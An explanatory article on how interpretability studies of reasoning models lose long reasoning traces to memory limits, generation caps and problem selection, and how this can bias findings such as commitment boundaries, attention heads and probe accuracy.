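# How leaving out long reasoning traces biases interpretability findings

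## Reasoning traces and how researchers look inside them

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long text to work through a question before answering it. The reasoning trace is all the text between the question and the final answer. Its length is measured in tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a model while it writes a trace. They often leave out the longest traces, mostly because the analysis would run out of memory or computing time, so their findings are based on the shorter ones.

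In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tested where in a trace a model settles on its answer. They cut each trace after every sentence, made the model answer immediately, and recorded its confidence. Confidence typically jumped at a single sentence, well before the trace ended, and later sentences barely changed the answer. They call that sentence the commitment boundary and present it as a general feature of how reasoning models work. However, they report in an appendix that for two of their three models they analysed only traces that "do not cause Out Of Memory errors", which excludes traces that did not fit in the graphics card's memory. In the Limitations section, they warn of bias from two other filters but do not mention this one.

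In the paper's own data on the third model, gpt-oss-20b, traces tended to be longer when the model made confident wrong guesses before its final answer. On a set of competition mathematics problems, traces with such a guess averaged 688 tokens, against 306 for traces that went straight to the answer. On logic puzzles, the median length rose from 1,126 tokens with one such guess to 7,034 with four. If the other two models behave the same way, the memory filter removed a larger share of the traces in which the model changed its answer most often. It is not known whether the boundary would move if those traces were included.

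### Inside the model

A language model takes in all the text so far, computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. A reasoning model works the same way, but its developers have trained it to write a long reasoning trace before it answers. A special marker separates the trace from the answer, so a model that never writes the marker never gives a proper answer. Much interpretability work uses "distilled" models, which are smaller models that developers have trained on the output of a large reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1.

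A model passes its input through a stack of layers to produce a prediction. Each token position has a list of numbers, a few thousand long in models of the size discussed here, and every layer reads that list and adds to the numbers in it. Researchers call this list the residual stream, and they call the numbers the model computes along the way activations. Each layer has two main parts. The attention heads move information between positions. At each token, a head gives a weight to every earlier token and brings in information in proportion to the weights. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the list at each position separately.

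### The main measurements

Researchers can read attention weights directly. For one head and one trace, the weights form a table whose entry $a_{ij}$, in the notation of *FROST* (2026), is the weight from token $i$ to token $j$. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied a 48-layer distilled model whose traces averaged 4,208 tokens, which gives nearly nine million usable entries per head. The researchers averaged these entries into a sentence-by-sentence table and looked for receiver heads, which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences. They scored each head by the kurtosis of its attention, a statistic that is large when a few values are far above the rest. Heads that scored high on one half of the problems tended to score high on the other half (a correlation of 0.67). The paper notes that a high attention weight does not prove that the earlier sentence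 had any effect.

A linear probe is a small predictor that researchers fit to a model's activations without changing the model. They record the activation vector $h$ at some position and choose weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ approximates a property they want to predict. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, fitted probes to predict the number of tokens still to come. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the probe was off by about 37 tokens on average, compared with 70 for the best constant guess. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, used probes to predict which steps of a trace matter. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations and easy to read out, but the model may not use it.

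To find out what information the model uses, researchers have to intervene on it. In activation patching, they run the model on a clean input and a corrupted one, then copy a single activation from the clean run into the corrupted run. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) explains that if the right output returns, that activation carries information the model needs for the task. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) describes the reverse procedure, which puts corrupted activations into a clean run and measures how much the output degrades. Ablation is a cruder method in which researchers switch a component off, often by setting its output to zero, and see what the model can no longer do. When Bogdan and colleagues ablated receiver heads, accuracy fell further than when they ablated heads at random.

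Raw activations are hard to read because a single neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, give the general form:

$$z = f(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \tilde{h}' = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector and $z$ is a much longer vector, often 32 times as long, in which nearly every entry is zero. The function $f$ keeps the entries of $z$ from going negative. Each entry is a feature, and researchers work out what it stands for by looking at the texts that activate it most. In a sparse autoencoder, the output $\tilde{h}'$ should reproduce $h$. A transcoder has the same form but predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP.

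Transcoders let researchers trace how features act on one another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build an attribution graph for one output token on one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the possible output tokens, and error terms for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. Each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another. To make these effects add up exactly, they hold the attention patterns fixed, so a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the heads moved it. They then prune the graph, which typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the behavior explained by a fifth, and test what remains by perturbing features. The aim is to find a circuit, a set of connected components that carries out an identifiable computation. A trace of 4,208 tokens contains 4,208 predictions that such a graph could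 explain, and Hanna and colleagues note that the number of active features grows in proportion to input length.

Resampling needs no access to activations. Bogdan and colleagues pick a sentence in a trace and let the model continue 100 times from just after that sentence and 100 times from just before it. From the second batch, they keep only the continuations in which the replacement sentence differs in meaning from the original, then compare the final answers across the two batches. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt changed the answers more than sentences that carried out calculations.

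They also found a weakness in forcing an immediate answer, the method behind the commitment boundary. In one trace, the model had to count the binary digits of a base-16 number and turned to a correct method in the thirteenth sentence. Accuracy rose sharply at that sentence under resampling, but not with forced answers, because the model had not yet done the calculation. Resampling has its own length problem, though, because each continuation is a new trace that may run too long.

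### Four ways to lose a long trace

Experimenters set a generation cap, a number of tokens at which the software stops the model even if it hasn't finished. Merzouk and colleagues set theirs at 1,024 tokens to save computing time and excluded every text that reached it. For Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, this removed under 0.5% of the texts on GSM8K, about 15 to 16% on the harder MATH problems, and 31 to 37.5% on OpenThoughts-1k, a collection of long reasoning problems. A capped trace gives researchers its opening and a minimum length, but not its full length or the answer. Statisticians call a length censored when only its minimum is known. Merzouk and colleagues had good reason not to treat the minimum as the true length, because the probe would have learned to predict lengths that were too low. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) likewise does not try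 to extract a program from an unfinished trace.

A trace may also finish but be longer than the analysis limit, the length beyond which researchers do not run their method. The memory filter of Scalena and colleagues drops traces for this reason. This is the most favorable kind of loss because researchers still have the full text, its length and the answer, and lack only the internal measurement. They can count the dropped traces and compare them with the kept ones on anything visible in the text.

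Other studies analyze only part of each trace. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on a distilled 7-billion-parameter model, using sequences of 1,024 tokens. They drew 108 million tokens from a set of 103,000 mathematical problems, or roughly one sequence per problem. For a long trace, that sequence is most likely the opening. They report that the model's reasoning pathway stays the same whatever the problem's difficulty, and its dominant feature reached nearly equal strength on easy, medium and hard problems (75.2, 72.8 and 73.9). But the autoencoder had little chance of learning a feature that appears only late in long traces. When a trace is shortened, the researcher has internal measurements only for the early part, even if the rest exists as text.

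The last kind of loss comes from the choice of questions and models, before any measurement. Bogdan and colleagues ran their model ten times on each of 1,000 problems and picked ten that it solved between 25 and 75% of the time. They kept one correct and one incorrect trace per problem, 20 in all. This suits resampling, since a sentence can hardly shift an answer that never varies, but it excludes every problem that the model always fails. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) avoided reasoning models altogether. They built attribution graphs for the steps of an instruction-tuned model because, they argued, the "convoluted reasoning paths" of reasoning models can obscure the basic computations in a single step. Bogdan and colleagues could still go back to their screening runs, but when nobody has run a question, the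 missing traces can't even be counted.

One study can lose traces in several of these ways. Scalena and colleagues also capped generation at 16,384 tokens and dropped traces for questions the model could answer correctly without reasoning. Those questions were probably easy and their traces short, so dropping them may shift the sample in the opposite direction from the memory filter.

### What the number is meant to describe

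How much a missing trace matters depends on the target quantity, meaning the number a study aims to estimate and the population of traces or tokens it refers to. "The model commits about halfway through" could be a claim about the traces that fitted in memory, all traces that finished under the cap, or everything the model would write without a cap. The claim can be true of the first population and false of the third. Merzouk and colleagues state their choice explicitly: "All results condition on natural termination". Readers of *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* have to work out its condition from the appendix.

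The population can consist of traces or of tokens, and the two give different averages. Let trace $i$ have $T_i$ tokens, of which a share $m_i$ express doubt. Over $N$ traces, the average per trace is $\frac{1}{N}\sum m_i$, and the average per token is $\sum T_i m_i / \sum T_i$, which gives long traces more weight. In an invented example, nine traces have 1,000 tokens each and a share of 20%, and a tenth has 30,000 tokens and a share of 60%. The average per trace is 24% and the average per token is about 51%. Leaving out the long trace lowers both to 20%, a fall of 4 points in the average per trace and about 31 points in the average per token.

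Published studies use both kinds of average. Bogdan and colleagues compute each head's score within a trace and then average over traces, so a very long trace counts no more than a short one. Results can also be averaged per question. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) uses exactly 100 traces for each of 60 competition problems, so its accuracy per trace equals its accuracy per question. Scalena and colleagues analyzed up to four valid traces per question for the two memory-limited models, so a question whose traces were all too long contributes nothing.

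Merzouk and colleagues weight every token position equally when they report a probe's error. On the OpenThoughts-1k test set, they excluded 31% of the texts. Each excluded text had reached the 1,024-token cap and was at least as long as any text they kept. Without the cap, the excluded texts would therefore have held at least 31% of the tokens the model wrote, and probably a good deal more.

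## Why long traces drop out of interpretability studies

A single graphics card with 80 GB of memory can run a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model while it writes a 16,000-token trace. But the same card can't hold all the data that some interpretability methods would extract from that trace, and other methods would take days to process it. This is because the memory or time needed to study a trace often grows much faster than its length in tokens, $T$. If the memory needed is proportional to $T^2$, for example, a trace ten times as long needs a hundred times as much memory, rather than the ten times it would need if the growth were proportional to $T$.

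### Memory

Attention patterns take up the most memory. Each head's table of attention weights has $T^2$ entries, and at the usual precision each entry takes two bytes. A researcher who saves the patterns of every head for one trace therefore needs

$$\text{layers} \times \text{heads per layer} \times T^2 \times 2 \text{ bytes}.$$

The distilled model that Bogdan and colleagues studied has 48 layers with 40 attention heads each, or 1,920 heads. The heads' attention patterns fill about 68 GB at the study's average trace length of 4,208 tokens and about 1 TB at 16,384 tokens. Nearly half of each pattern is zeros, because a token cannot attend to later tokens, but standard software stores the zeros too.

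Activations need much less space. The same model's residual stream has 5,120 numbers per token at each layer, so saving it at all 48 layers takes about 0.5 MB per token. The total space grows only in proportion to $T$.

| Trace length (tokens) | Attention patterns, 1,920 heads | Residual stream, 48 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 4 GB | 0.5 GB |
| 4,208 | 68 GB | 2.1 GB |
| 16,384 | 1,031 GB | 8.1 GB |
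| 100,000 | 38,400 GB | 49 GB |

A GPU with more memory raises the limit on trace length only modestly. The model's parameters occupy about 28 GB, which leaves about 52 GB free on an 80 GB card, enough to store the attention patterns for a trace of about 3,700 tokens. Doubling the free memory multiplies the longest possible trace by only $\sqrt{2}$, to about 5,200 tokens.

The limit also depends on how researchers write their analysis code. The average trace in Bogdan and colleagues' study is too long for all its patterns to fit on such a card at once. But they needed only sentence-by-sentence averages, which a program can compute one layer at a time, deleting the large tables as it goes. One layer's patterns take 1.4 GB at 4,208 tokens and about 21 GB at 16,384. Studies that drop traces because memory ran out might have kept some of them with a different program.

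Researchers can also choose a smaller model. *Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) studied traces with a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family. This model has 28 layers with 12 heads each, so its attention patterns for a 10,000-token trace would take about 67 GB, almost the same as the larger model's for 4,208 tokens. However, the findings then describe the smaller model, which may reason differently.

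Rosser and colleagues developed a way to avoid storing full patterns, and they give their own estimate of the cost it saves. For a text of 100,000 tokens, one pattern takes $100{,}000^2 \times 2$ bytes, or 20 GB. They then state that all the patterns of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with 34 layers of 8 heads, would take 3.84 TB. By their own figures, the total should be higher:

$$34 \times 8 \times 20 \text{ GB} = 5{,}440 \text{ GB} = 5.44 \text{ TB}.$$

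The 3.84 TB figure would be correct for 192 heads, but the model has 272, so the real figure is higher. The argument still holds, because no single graphics card has close to even 3.84 TB of memory.

### Why models can write traces that researchers can't analyze

Models handle long texts in ordinary use because they never store the attention patterns. Leaving out a scaling factor, each head computes

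$$S = QK^\top, \qquad P = \text{softmax}(S), \qquad O = PV.$$

The matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ (queries, keys and values) each have one row per token. The scores in $S$ measure how well each token's query matches each earlier token's key. Softmax turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1, which form the attention pattern $P$. The head passes only its output $O$ to the rest of the model, and $O$ has one row per token, so it grows in proportion to $T$.

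Programmers use this in fast attention kernels, small programs that run on the graphics card. The best known, FlashAttention, splits the pattern into blocks, computes one block at a time, adds that block's contribution to $O$ and discards the block. As Rosser and colleagues explain, the calculation is equivalent to the standard one, but its memory use grows only in proportion to $T$. The full pattern never exists in memory, so the kernel cannot return it. To see it, a researcher has to switch to a routine that builds the pattern in full.

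While a model writes, it keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens so it doesn't have to recompute them. For one 14-billion-parameter model, these take up about 3.2 GB at 16,384 tokens, compared with 1 TB for its attention patterns. A laboratory can therefore generate many traces that are too long to analyze using stored attention patterns on the same equipment.

*Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Lutzeyer and Guo, 2026) uses a geometric property of attention patterns to help detect wrong steps in written solutions. On a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, a normal run at the median text length took 27 to 150 milliseconds, and returning the attention patterns added only 2 to 16 milliseconds. Memory was the bigger problem. For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the patterns no longer fit once the text went beyond about 1,500 tokens. An 8-billion-parameter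 model takes up about 16 GB by itself, which leaves only about 8 GB for everything else.

The calculations that follow can also need a lot of memory. Kim and colleagues computed their geometric property for all layers at once. Depending on the model and benchmark, this took 61 to 577 MiB for a trace of median length and 266 to 7,937 MiB for the longest.

### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs reach their limit at much shorter lengths. Most of their nodes are active features, whose number grows in proportion to the input length $T$. Hanna and colleagues' software records the effect of each node on every other node in a matrix, so the size of the matrix grows with $T^2$.

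Suppose 1,500 features are active per token across all layers. A 10-token prompt then has 15,000 active features and a matrix of 225 million entries, which takes 0.45 GB at two bytes each. A 100-token prompt needs 45 GB, and a 4,208-token trace needs about 80 TB.

Computing time also grows. To find the effects on one node, the software runs a backward pass, a calculation through the model in reverse. It runs a separate pass for each node being explained, and each pass takes longer when the text is longer. Hanna and colleagues let users limit the number of nodes to explain, which keeps the matrix manageable, but the graph then doesn't show what activated the remaining features.

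Each graph covers only one output token, so a whole trace would need thousands of graphs, and the later ones would be far larger than the early ones. If the compute needed for a graph grows with the square of the length of the text before it, the total for a trace of $T$ tokens grows with $T^3$.

Rosser and colleagues write that many recent studies leave texts longer than 100 tokens to future work. They cite three examples, one of which applies attribution graphs to an Anthropic model. On the illustrative numbers above, a full matrix stops fitting on an ordinary research GPU at about 100 tokens.

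### Computing time

Intervention methods need little storage but many model runs. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, measured how long activation patching takes. They had a model solve word problems step by step and also answer them directly. They then copied the output of one attention head at one token of the written solution into the direct run and checked whether the answer changed. Each head-token pair needed its own run.

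Testing all the heads at one token took 29.58 seconds on one workstation card, so the total time grows in proportion to the length of the solution. That timing comes from running a non-reasoning model with only half a billion parameters on 32 short problems. At the same rate, a 4,208-token trace would take about 35 hours and a 16,384-token trace about five and a half days.

These estimates are low for many uses of patching because Dura and colleagues always copied activations into a short run, however long the written solution was. If a researcher patched activations within the long trace, each run would also take longer as the trace grew, and the total time would grow at least as fast as $T^2$.

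Bogdan and colleagues used an intervention that requires compute that grows faster than the length of the trace. They blocked all attention to one sentence, measured how much the model's predictions changed in every later sentence, and repeated this for each sentence in the trace. Their traces averaged 144 sentences. A trace twice as long has about twice as many sentences to block and twice as many tokens to process in each run, so the compute increases at least fourfold.

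Resampling is more expensive still, because the model has to write new text. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, used it to find single tokens at which the chance of a correct answer drops sharply. At every token of a solution, they let the model continue 64 times and counted how often it reached the right answer. A continuation from position $t$ adds about $T - t$ tokens. With $N$ continuations at each position, the model writes

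$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} N(T-t) = \frac{N\,T(T-1)}{2} \approx \frac{NT^2}{2}$$

tokens in total. With 64 continuations, that comes to 32 million tokens for a 1,000-token solution and about 567 million for a 4,208-token one.

Ko and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of mathematical problems: GSM1K (school arithmetic), MATH500 (harder problems) and AIME 2025 (competition problems). They report computing time in GPU-hours (one graphics card running for one hour). The last column is calculated from their figures.

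| Benchmark | Solutions analyzed | GPU-hours | GPU-hours per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM1K | 700 | 392 | 0.6 |
| MATH500 | 700 | 2,087 | 3.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 210 | 1,568 | 7.5 |

The total of 4,047 GPU-hours equals almost 170 days on one card. None of the seven models wrote a reasoning trace in the sense used here, because the Llama and Gemma models are ordinary instruction-tuned models and Ko and colleagues ran the Qwen3 models with thinking mode switched off. The same experiment on full reasoning traces would have taken far more GPU time.

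To save time, the researchers also sampled 100 problems each from GSM1K and MATH500 instead of using the full sets, and they limited the length of the continuations. If none of the continuations succeeded for 20 tokens in a row, they treated the solution as beyond recovery and stopped testing it. This rule cuts short the testing of failed solutions in particular, so the study has no measurements from the late parts of many of them.

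Bogdan and colleagues resampled at the start of each sentence, which requires far fewer new tokens than resampling at every token. With 100 continuations per sentence, an average trace requires about 30 million new tokens. But a longer trace has more sentences, so the total still grows with the square of the trace length $T$. At 16,384 tokens, one trace would require about 460 million new tokens.

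Wider spacing can also miss what the researcher is looking for. When Ko and colleagues compared success rates only at every fourth token, they found just 41% of the sharp drops they had found by testing every token, often because the success rate had recovered before the next test. Sentence-level resampling may still suit questions about plans and changes of direction, which usually take a whole sentence to express.

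### The limits that studies set

A measurement can't include a trace that the model never finished, even if the measurement takes little compute. Linear probes need only stored activations, yet Merzouk and colleagues capped their texts at 1,024 tokens. A 16,384-token trace uses as many tokens as 16 traces of 1,024, so a few long traces can use up much of a small token budget.

*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), which shares authors with *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tests whether researchers can compress a trace by keeping only the parts where the model was especially certain or uncertain about the next token. Its cap of 16,384 tokens was also "dictated by our compute availability", and the researchers discarded every trace that had not finished by then.

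That study's design explains why computing power was scarce. The researchers sampled eight traces for each of 290 questions from each of six models, the largest of which has about 120 billion parameters. They compressed each trace to 11 different sizes, using five ways of choosing sentences and seven of choosing tokens. They also repeated the token experiments with the original activations restored, so one trace could require up to 209 separate answers. A higher cap would have required more computing power to write the traces and run many of these tests.

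The table lists the main limits and selection rules in the studies discussed so far, with the reasons that the researchers give.

| Study | Rule | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Scalena and colleagues | Drop traces that exceed memory, for two of three models | Memory |
| Merzouk and colleagues | Cap texts at 1,024 tokens and exclude those that reach the cap | Computing time |
| *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* | Cap traces at 16,384 tokens and discard unfinished ones | Computing power |
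| Ko and colleagues | Cap continuations at 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, depending on the benchmark | Computing time |
| Kim and colleagues | Cut inputs to 2,048 tokens | Fit with the task and available data |
| Cheng and colleagues | Train the sparse autoencoder on 1,024-token sequences | None |
| Bogdan and colleagues | Pick ten problems that the model solves 25 to 75% of the time | Challenging problems |
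| Zhao and colleagues | Use an instruction-tuned model that is not a reasoning model | Clearer view of single steps |

Better equipment or software can remove a limit set by memory or computing time, but a rule chosen for scientific reasons stays until researchers change the study design. A memory limit filters traces by length directly, while a rule about accuracy affects length only to the extent that harder problems lead to longer traces.

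### Limits set by cost

Ko and colleagues' token caps were most restrictive, relative to the length needed, on the competition problems. They let the original solution run to 8,192 tokens but stopped each continuation at 4,096, because longer ones would have made resampling infeasible. A continuation that starts early in a long solution can therefore hit its cap before it reaches an answer. When they later tested their trained models' accuracy on the same problems, they allowed 32,768 tokens. The higher cap was feasible there because the test needed only one answer per problem, while resampling needed 64 continuations from every token.

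Kim and colleagues applied two limits, and neither had much effect. The memory limit of their 24 GB card affected only the timing measurements, which they made on random inputs of the same lengths as the real ones. They left out texts that didn't fit and kept 98% of the steps overall, including 100% of those for school arithmetic and 97% of those for the two sets of olympiad-level problems.

Their cut at 2,048 tokens did affect the main results, but they report that it removed only eight whole steps, from four solutions, out of 14,906 steps in 1,994 solutions. They kept those four solutions in the accuracy calculation and counted a solution as a failure if its first error came after the cut, where the method could not detect it. The missing text could therefore have changed the results very little. The solutions were short, though, because they came from ordinary models with at most 8 billion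 parameters. The same cut would remove more than half of an average trace in Bogdan and colleagues' study.

### An unexplained limit

Cheng and colleagues do not explain what they did with the part of a trace beyond 1,024 tokens. Their totals come to roughly one sequence per problem, which suggests that they discarded it. If they had split whole traces into several sequences and used them all, the model's traces would have averaged only about 1,050 tokens. A larger model from the same family averaged 4,208 tokens on problems that Bogdan and colleagues selected for difficulty. That selection makes the comparison rough, but an average near 1,050 tokens would still be surprisingly low.

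Storage may be one reason for the limit. Cheng and colleagues recorded activations at only one layer, with 3,584 numbers per token. Saving these for the 108 million tokens they collected takes about 770 GB. Keeping every token would have taken about 3.1 TB if the traces averaged 4,208 tokens. Storage per trace grows only in proportion to $T$, but a sparse autoencoder needs so many traces that the total is still large.

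### Rules with other purposes

Bogdan and colleagues chose problems by accuracy because they wanted challenging ones. They probably used only 10 partly because resampling takes so much compute. Each trace took about 30 million tokens to resample, so their 20 traces took roughly 600 million. A hundred problems would have taken ten times as many.

They also left out the ends of the traces they kept. Once more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer, they treated the model as having settled and did not analyze the later sentences. This makes sense for a study of what changes the answer, since little can change it after that point, but it means their results do not describe what the model does when it keeps checking for a long time after it has settled.

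Zhao and colleagues avoided reasoning models for clarity, but the computation required might have forced the same choice. They describe their method as too computationally intensive for practical use, even on an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model. Long traces would require more computation because they contain many more steps to graph, each with more text before it.

A selection rule can still exclude traces when memory is no longer a limit, as happened in Rosser and colleagues' study. Their method let them examine traces of 10,000 tokens or more without storing the full patterns. But they chose problems by applying Bogdan and colleagues' accuracy rule to a set of 500, which excluded those the model always failed, even though their traces would have fitted in memory.

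## What kinds of traces a length limit removes

Leaving out long traces distorts a finding only if they differ from short ones in what the study measures. Long traces tend to come from harder questions, end in wrong answers more often, and contain more abandoned attempts and repetition. These tendencies vary in strength between models and tasks, and sometimes reverse.

A trace can be long because its question needs a lot of work, or because one attempt ran longer than others at the same question. In the first case, a length limit changes which questions a study covers. In the second, the study keeps the question but includes only the shorter attempts at it.

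### Harder questions and wrong answers

*Fuel Gauge* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared trace length with accuracy for several model families, on questions about text, images and video. Traces were longer where accuracy was lower. But the paper used accuracy as its measure of difficulty, so the result can't show whether long traces go with hard questions or with wrong answers.

Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, measured the difficulty of 400 visual puzzles by the time people needed. Reasoning models wrote longer traces for harder puzzles, but the rank correlation was only 0.16 to 0.30, so trace length is a weak guide to what people find hard.

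The link between length and wrong answers is much stronger. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (Chen, 2026) studied routing, which means choosing the best model for each question. It drew 30 responses to each of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500 from three models, with a generation cap of 65,536 tokens. Two of the models, Nemotron Nano 9B and Nemotron Super 49B, are reasoning models, and both answered about 96% correctly. Nano's median response was 1,833 tokens when correct and 9,924 when wrong. For Super, the medians were 2,184 and 12,265. A randomly chosen wrong response from Nano is longer than a randomly chosen correct one 89% of the time.

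*The Shape of Overthinking* reports trace lengths in words for 12 combinations of model and question set, and the median wrong trace was longer than the median correct one in all of them. The gap varied a lot. The median wrong trace was 1.6 times as long for Qwen3-8B on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 6.3 times as long for Phi-4-reasoning on the AIME 2024 competition problems.

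### Long and short attempts at the same question

All these comparisons pool different questions, so hard questions could account for both the length and the errors. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) controlled for this. They collected 16 traces per question from each of ten reasoning models, using 300 competition mathematics questions and the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond. They then subtracted the question's average from each trace's length and correctness, which left only the differences between attempts at the same question.

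For most models, shorter attempts at a question were more often correct. This pattern was most consistent on hard mathematics and mixed on easy mathematics, where longer attempts sometimes did better for some of the DeepSeek models. A length limit therefore raises the share of correct attempts most on hard questions, provided that some attempts at those questions are short enough to be kept.

Wang also compared correct and wrong traces on the same question, but with only one trace per model, so the comparison is between different models. Correct traces were shorter on the visual puzzles and on a set of intuitive reasoning questions, where the difference was about 28%. On Cortes, a test of relational reasoning, correct traces were about 36% longer than wrong ones when Wang analyzed the models alone, but shorter when the analysis included people's answers to the same questions. Each model made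 only five to eight errors on this test, too few to establish which result is right.

### Failed branches

A long attempt may go wrong because it contains failed branches, lines of reasoning that the model starts and then abandons. Feng and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet convert each trace into a graph of steps and mark the steps in failed branches. The share of steps in failed branches predicted wrong answers more consistently than length did, for all ten models and in both mathematics and science.

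They then tested whether failed branches cause errors. They took 240 traces that ended in a wrong answer, cut each one off after a failed branch, and let the model continue eight times. They repeated this with the branch deleted, and again with a short summary in its place. The table shows how often the continuations reached the correct answer.

| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarized |
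|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the branch raised accuracy by about 8 to 14 percentage points. Part of that gain may come from the choice of traces. Every trace had failed, so a longer piece of one is likely to contain more of whatever went wrong. Similar branches might do less harm in a typical trace, and in a trace that ended correctly they may even have helped the model rule something out.

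### Bursts of backtracking

*The Shape of Overthinking* examines when models reconsider earlier work, mainly using 6,000 traces by Qwen3-8B on AIME problems. The same model, with its reasoning mode off, scored how strongly each line of a trace reconsidered earlier steps. The researchers counted two or more high-scoring lines as a burst if each began within 500 words of the one before.

With the threshold at 50, correct traces for the 2024 problems averaged 1.2 bursts and wrong ones averaged 4.0. For 2025, the averages were 1.4 and 3.4. Longer traces have more room for bursts, so the researchers also divided each trace into 20 equal parts. In the last part, wrong traces still had several times as many backtracks per line as correct ones.

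But roughly 80% of the correct traces also contained at least one backtrack at this threshold, usually earlier than in wrong traces. If a study of how models correct themselves leaves out long traces, it will therefore still include plenty of early, isolated corrections. It will include far fewer repeated late reversals, and it will lose the attempts that recovered only after a long time.

### What happens as the limit gets tighter

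The researchers also applied a series of word limits to these traces and measured the accuracy of what was left.

| Word limit | Traces dropped, both years | Accuracy, AIME 2024 | Accuracy, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 73.2% | 64.5% |
| 12,000 | 34.3% | 80.6% | 71.7% |
| 10,000 | 44.3% | 82.9% | 68.0% |
| 8,000 | 55.7% | 71.9% | 54.4% |
| 5,000 | 78.3% | 45.7% | 35.9% |
| 2,000 | 99.8% | 10.0% | 6.7% |

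A moderate limit raises accuracy because it removes more wrong traces than correct ones. Accuracy then collapses under tighter limits, even though short traces are usually more accurate. The likely reason is that the score appears to be an average over questions, with a question counted as zero if none of its traces remain. With 30 questions per year, 10.0% is three questions and 6.7% is two. At 2,000 words, only about a dozen of the 6,000 traces remain, so nearly every question must have none.

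If that is right, the table shows both kinds of loss. As the limit tightens to about 10,000 words, it mainly removes the longer, less successful attempts. Below that, it increasingly removes whole questions. A researcher who averaged over the surviving traces instead would probably see high accuracy at the tightest limits, and might not notice that the hard questions were missing.

### The hardest problems do not always get the longest traces

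In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle and varied the size of each. In one of them, Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves $N$ disks between three pegs, and the shortest solution takes $2^N - 1$ moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens.

Traces at first became longer as the puzzles grew, then became shorter near the size at which accuracy fell to almost zero, even though most were well below the token limit. The drop in length was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A study that excluded long traces from its analysis could therefore keep failed attempts at the largest puzzles and lose successful attempts at medium-sized ones.

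Critics objected that the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles need more output than the models can produce, so failing them is weak evidence about reasoning. In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed puzzles with more than 12 disks, but replied that accuracy already collapses at seven or eight disks, where a solution takes between 100 and 300 moves and easily fits within the output limit. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255.

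A second objection concerned River Crossing, in which pairs of people cross a river under rules about who may be together. Six or more pairs cannot cross with a boat for three, so a model that stops early on such a puzzle has not failed. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these sizes because solving them requires a boat for four, which they say changes the puzzle too much. They add that most models already fail with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves to solve.

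These replies defend the fall in accuracy better than the fall in trace length. The researchers analyzed only responses in the requested format, which included a list of moves. A trace that ran out of tokens before reaching its answer would probably have been excluded. If many traces at the largest sizes ran out this way, the filter removed the longest ones and lowered the average length. The models also date from early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, the experiments are a good reason not to treat trace length as a measure of difficulty.

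### Checking after the answer

Some traces are long because the model keeps checking an answer it has already found. In *TRACES*, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) made three reasoning models answer after every step of a trace. In traces that ended correctly, the first correct answer came within the first third of the steps on average. The models often restated the problem or recalled definitions before that point, and spent much more of the trace on verification and conclusions afterwards.

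The models probably really solved the problem later than the one-third mark. The researchers recorded the first step at which the forced answer was correct, even if it was a lucky guess that the model would have abandoned a few steps later.

They also tested how much of the checking was needless by stopping traces once verification took over. This saved 20 to 50% of tokens on standard benchmarks with little loss of accuracy. On BeyondAIME, a harder set of mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 4 to 14%, so some of the later steps were still useful.

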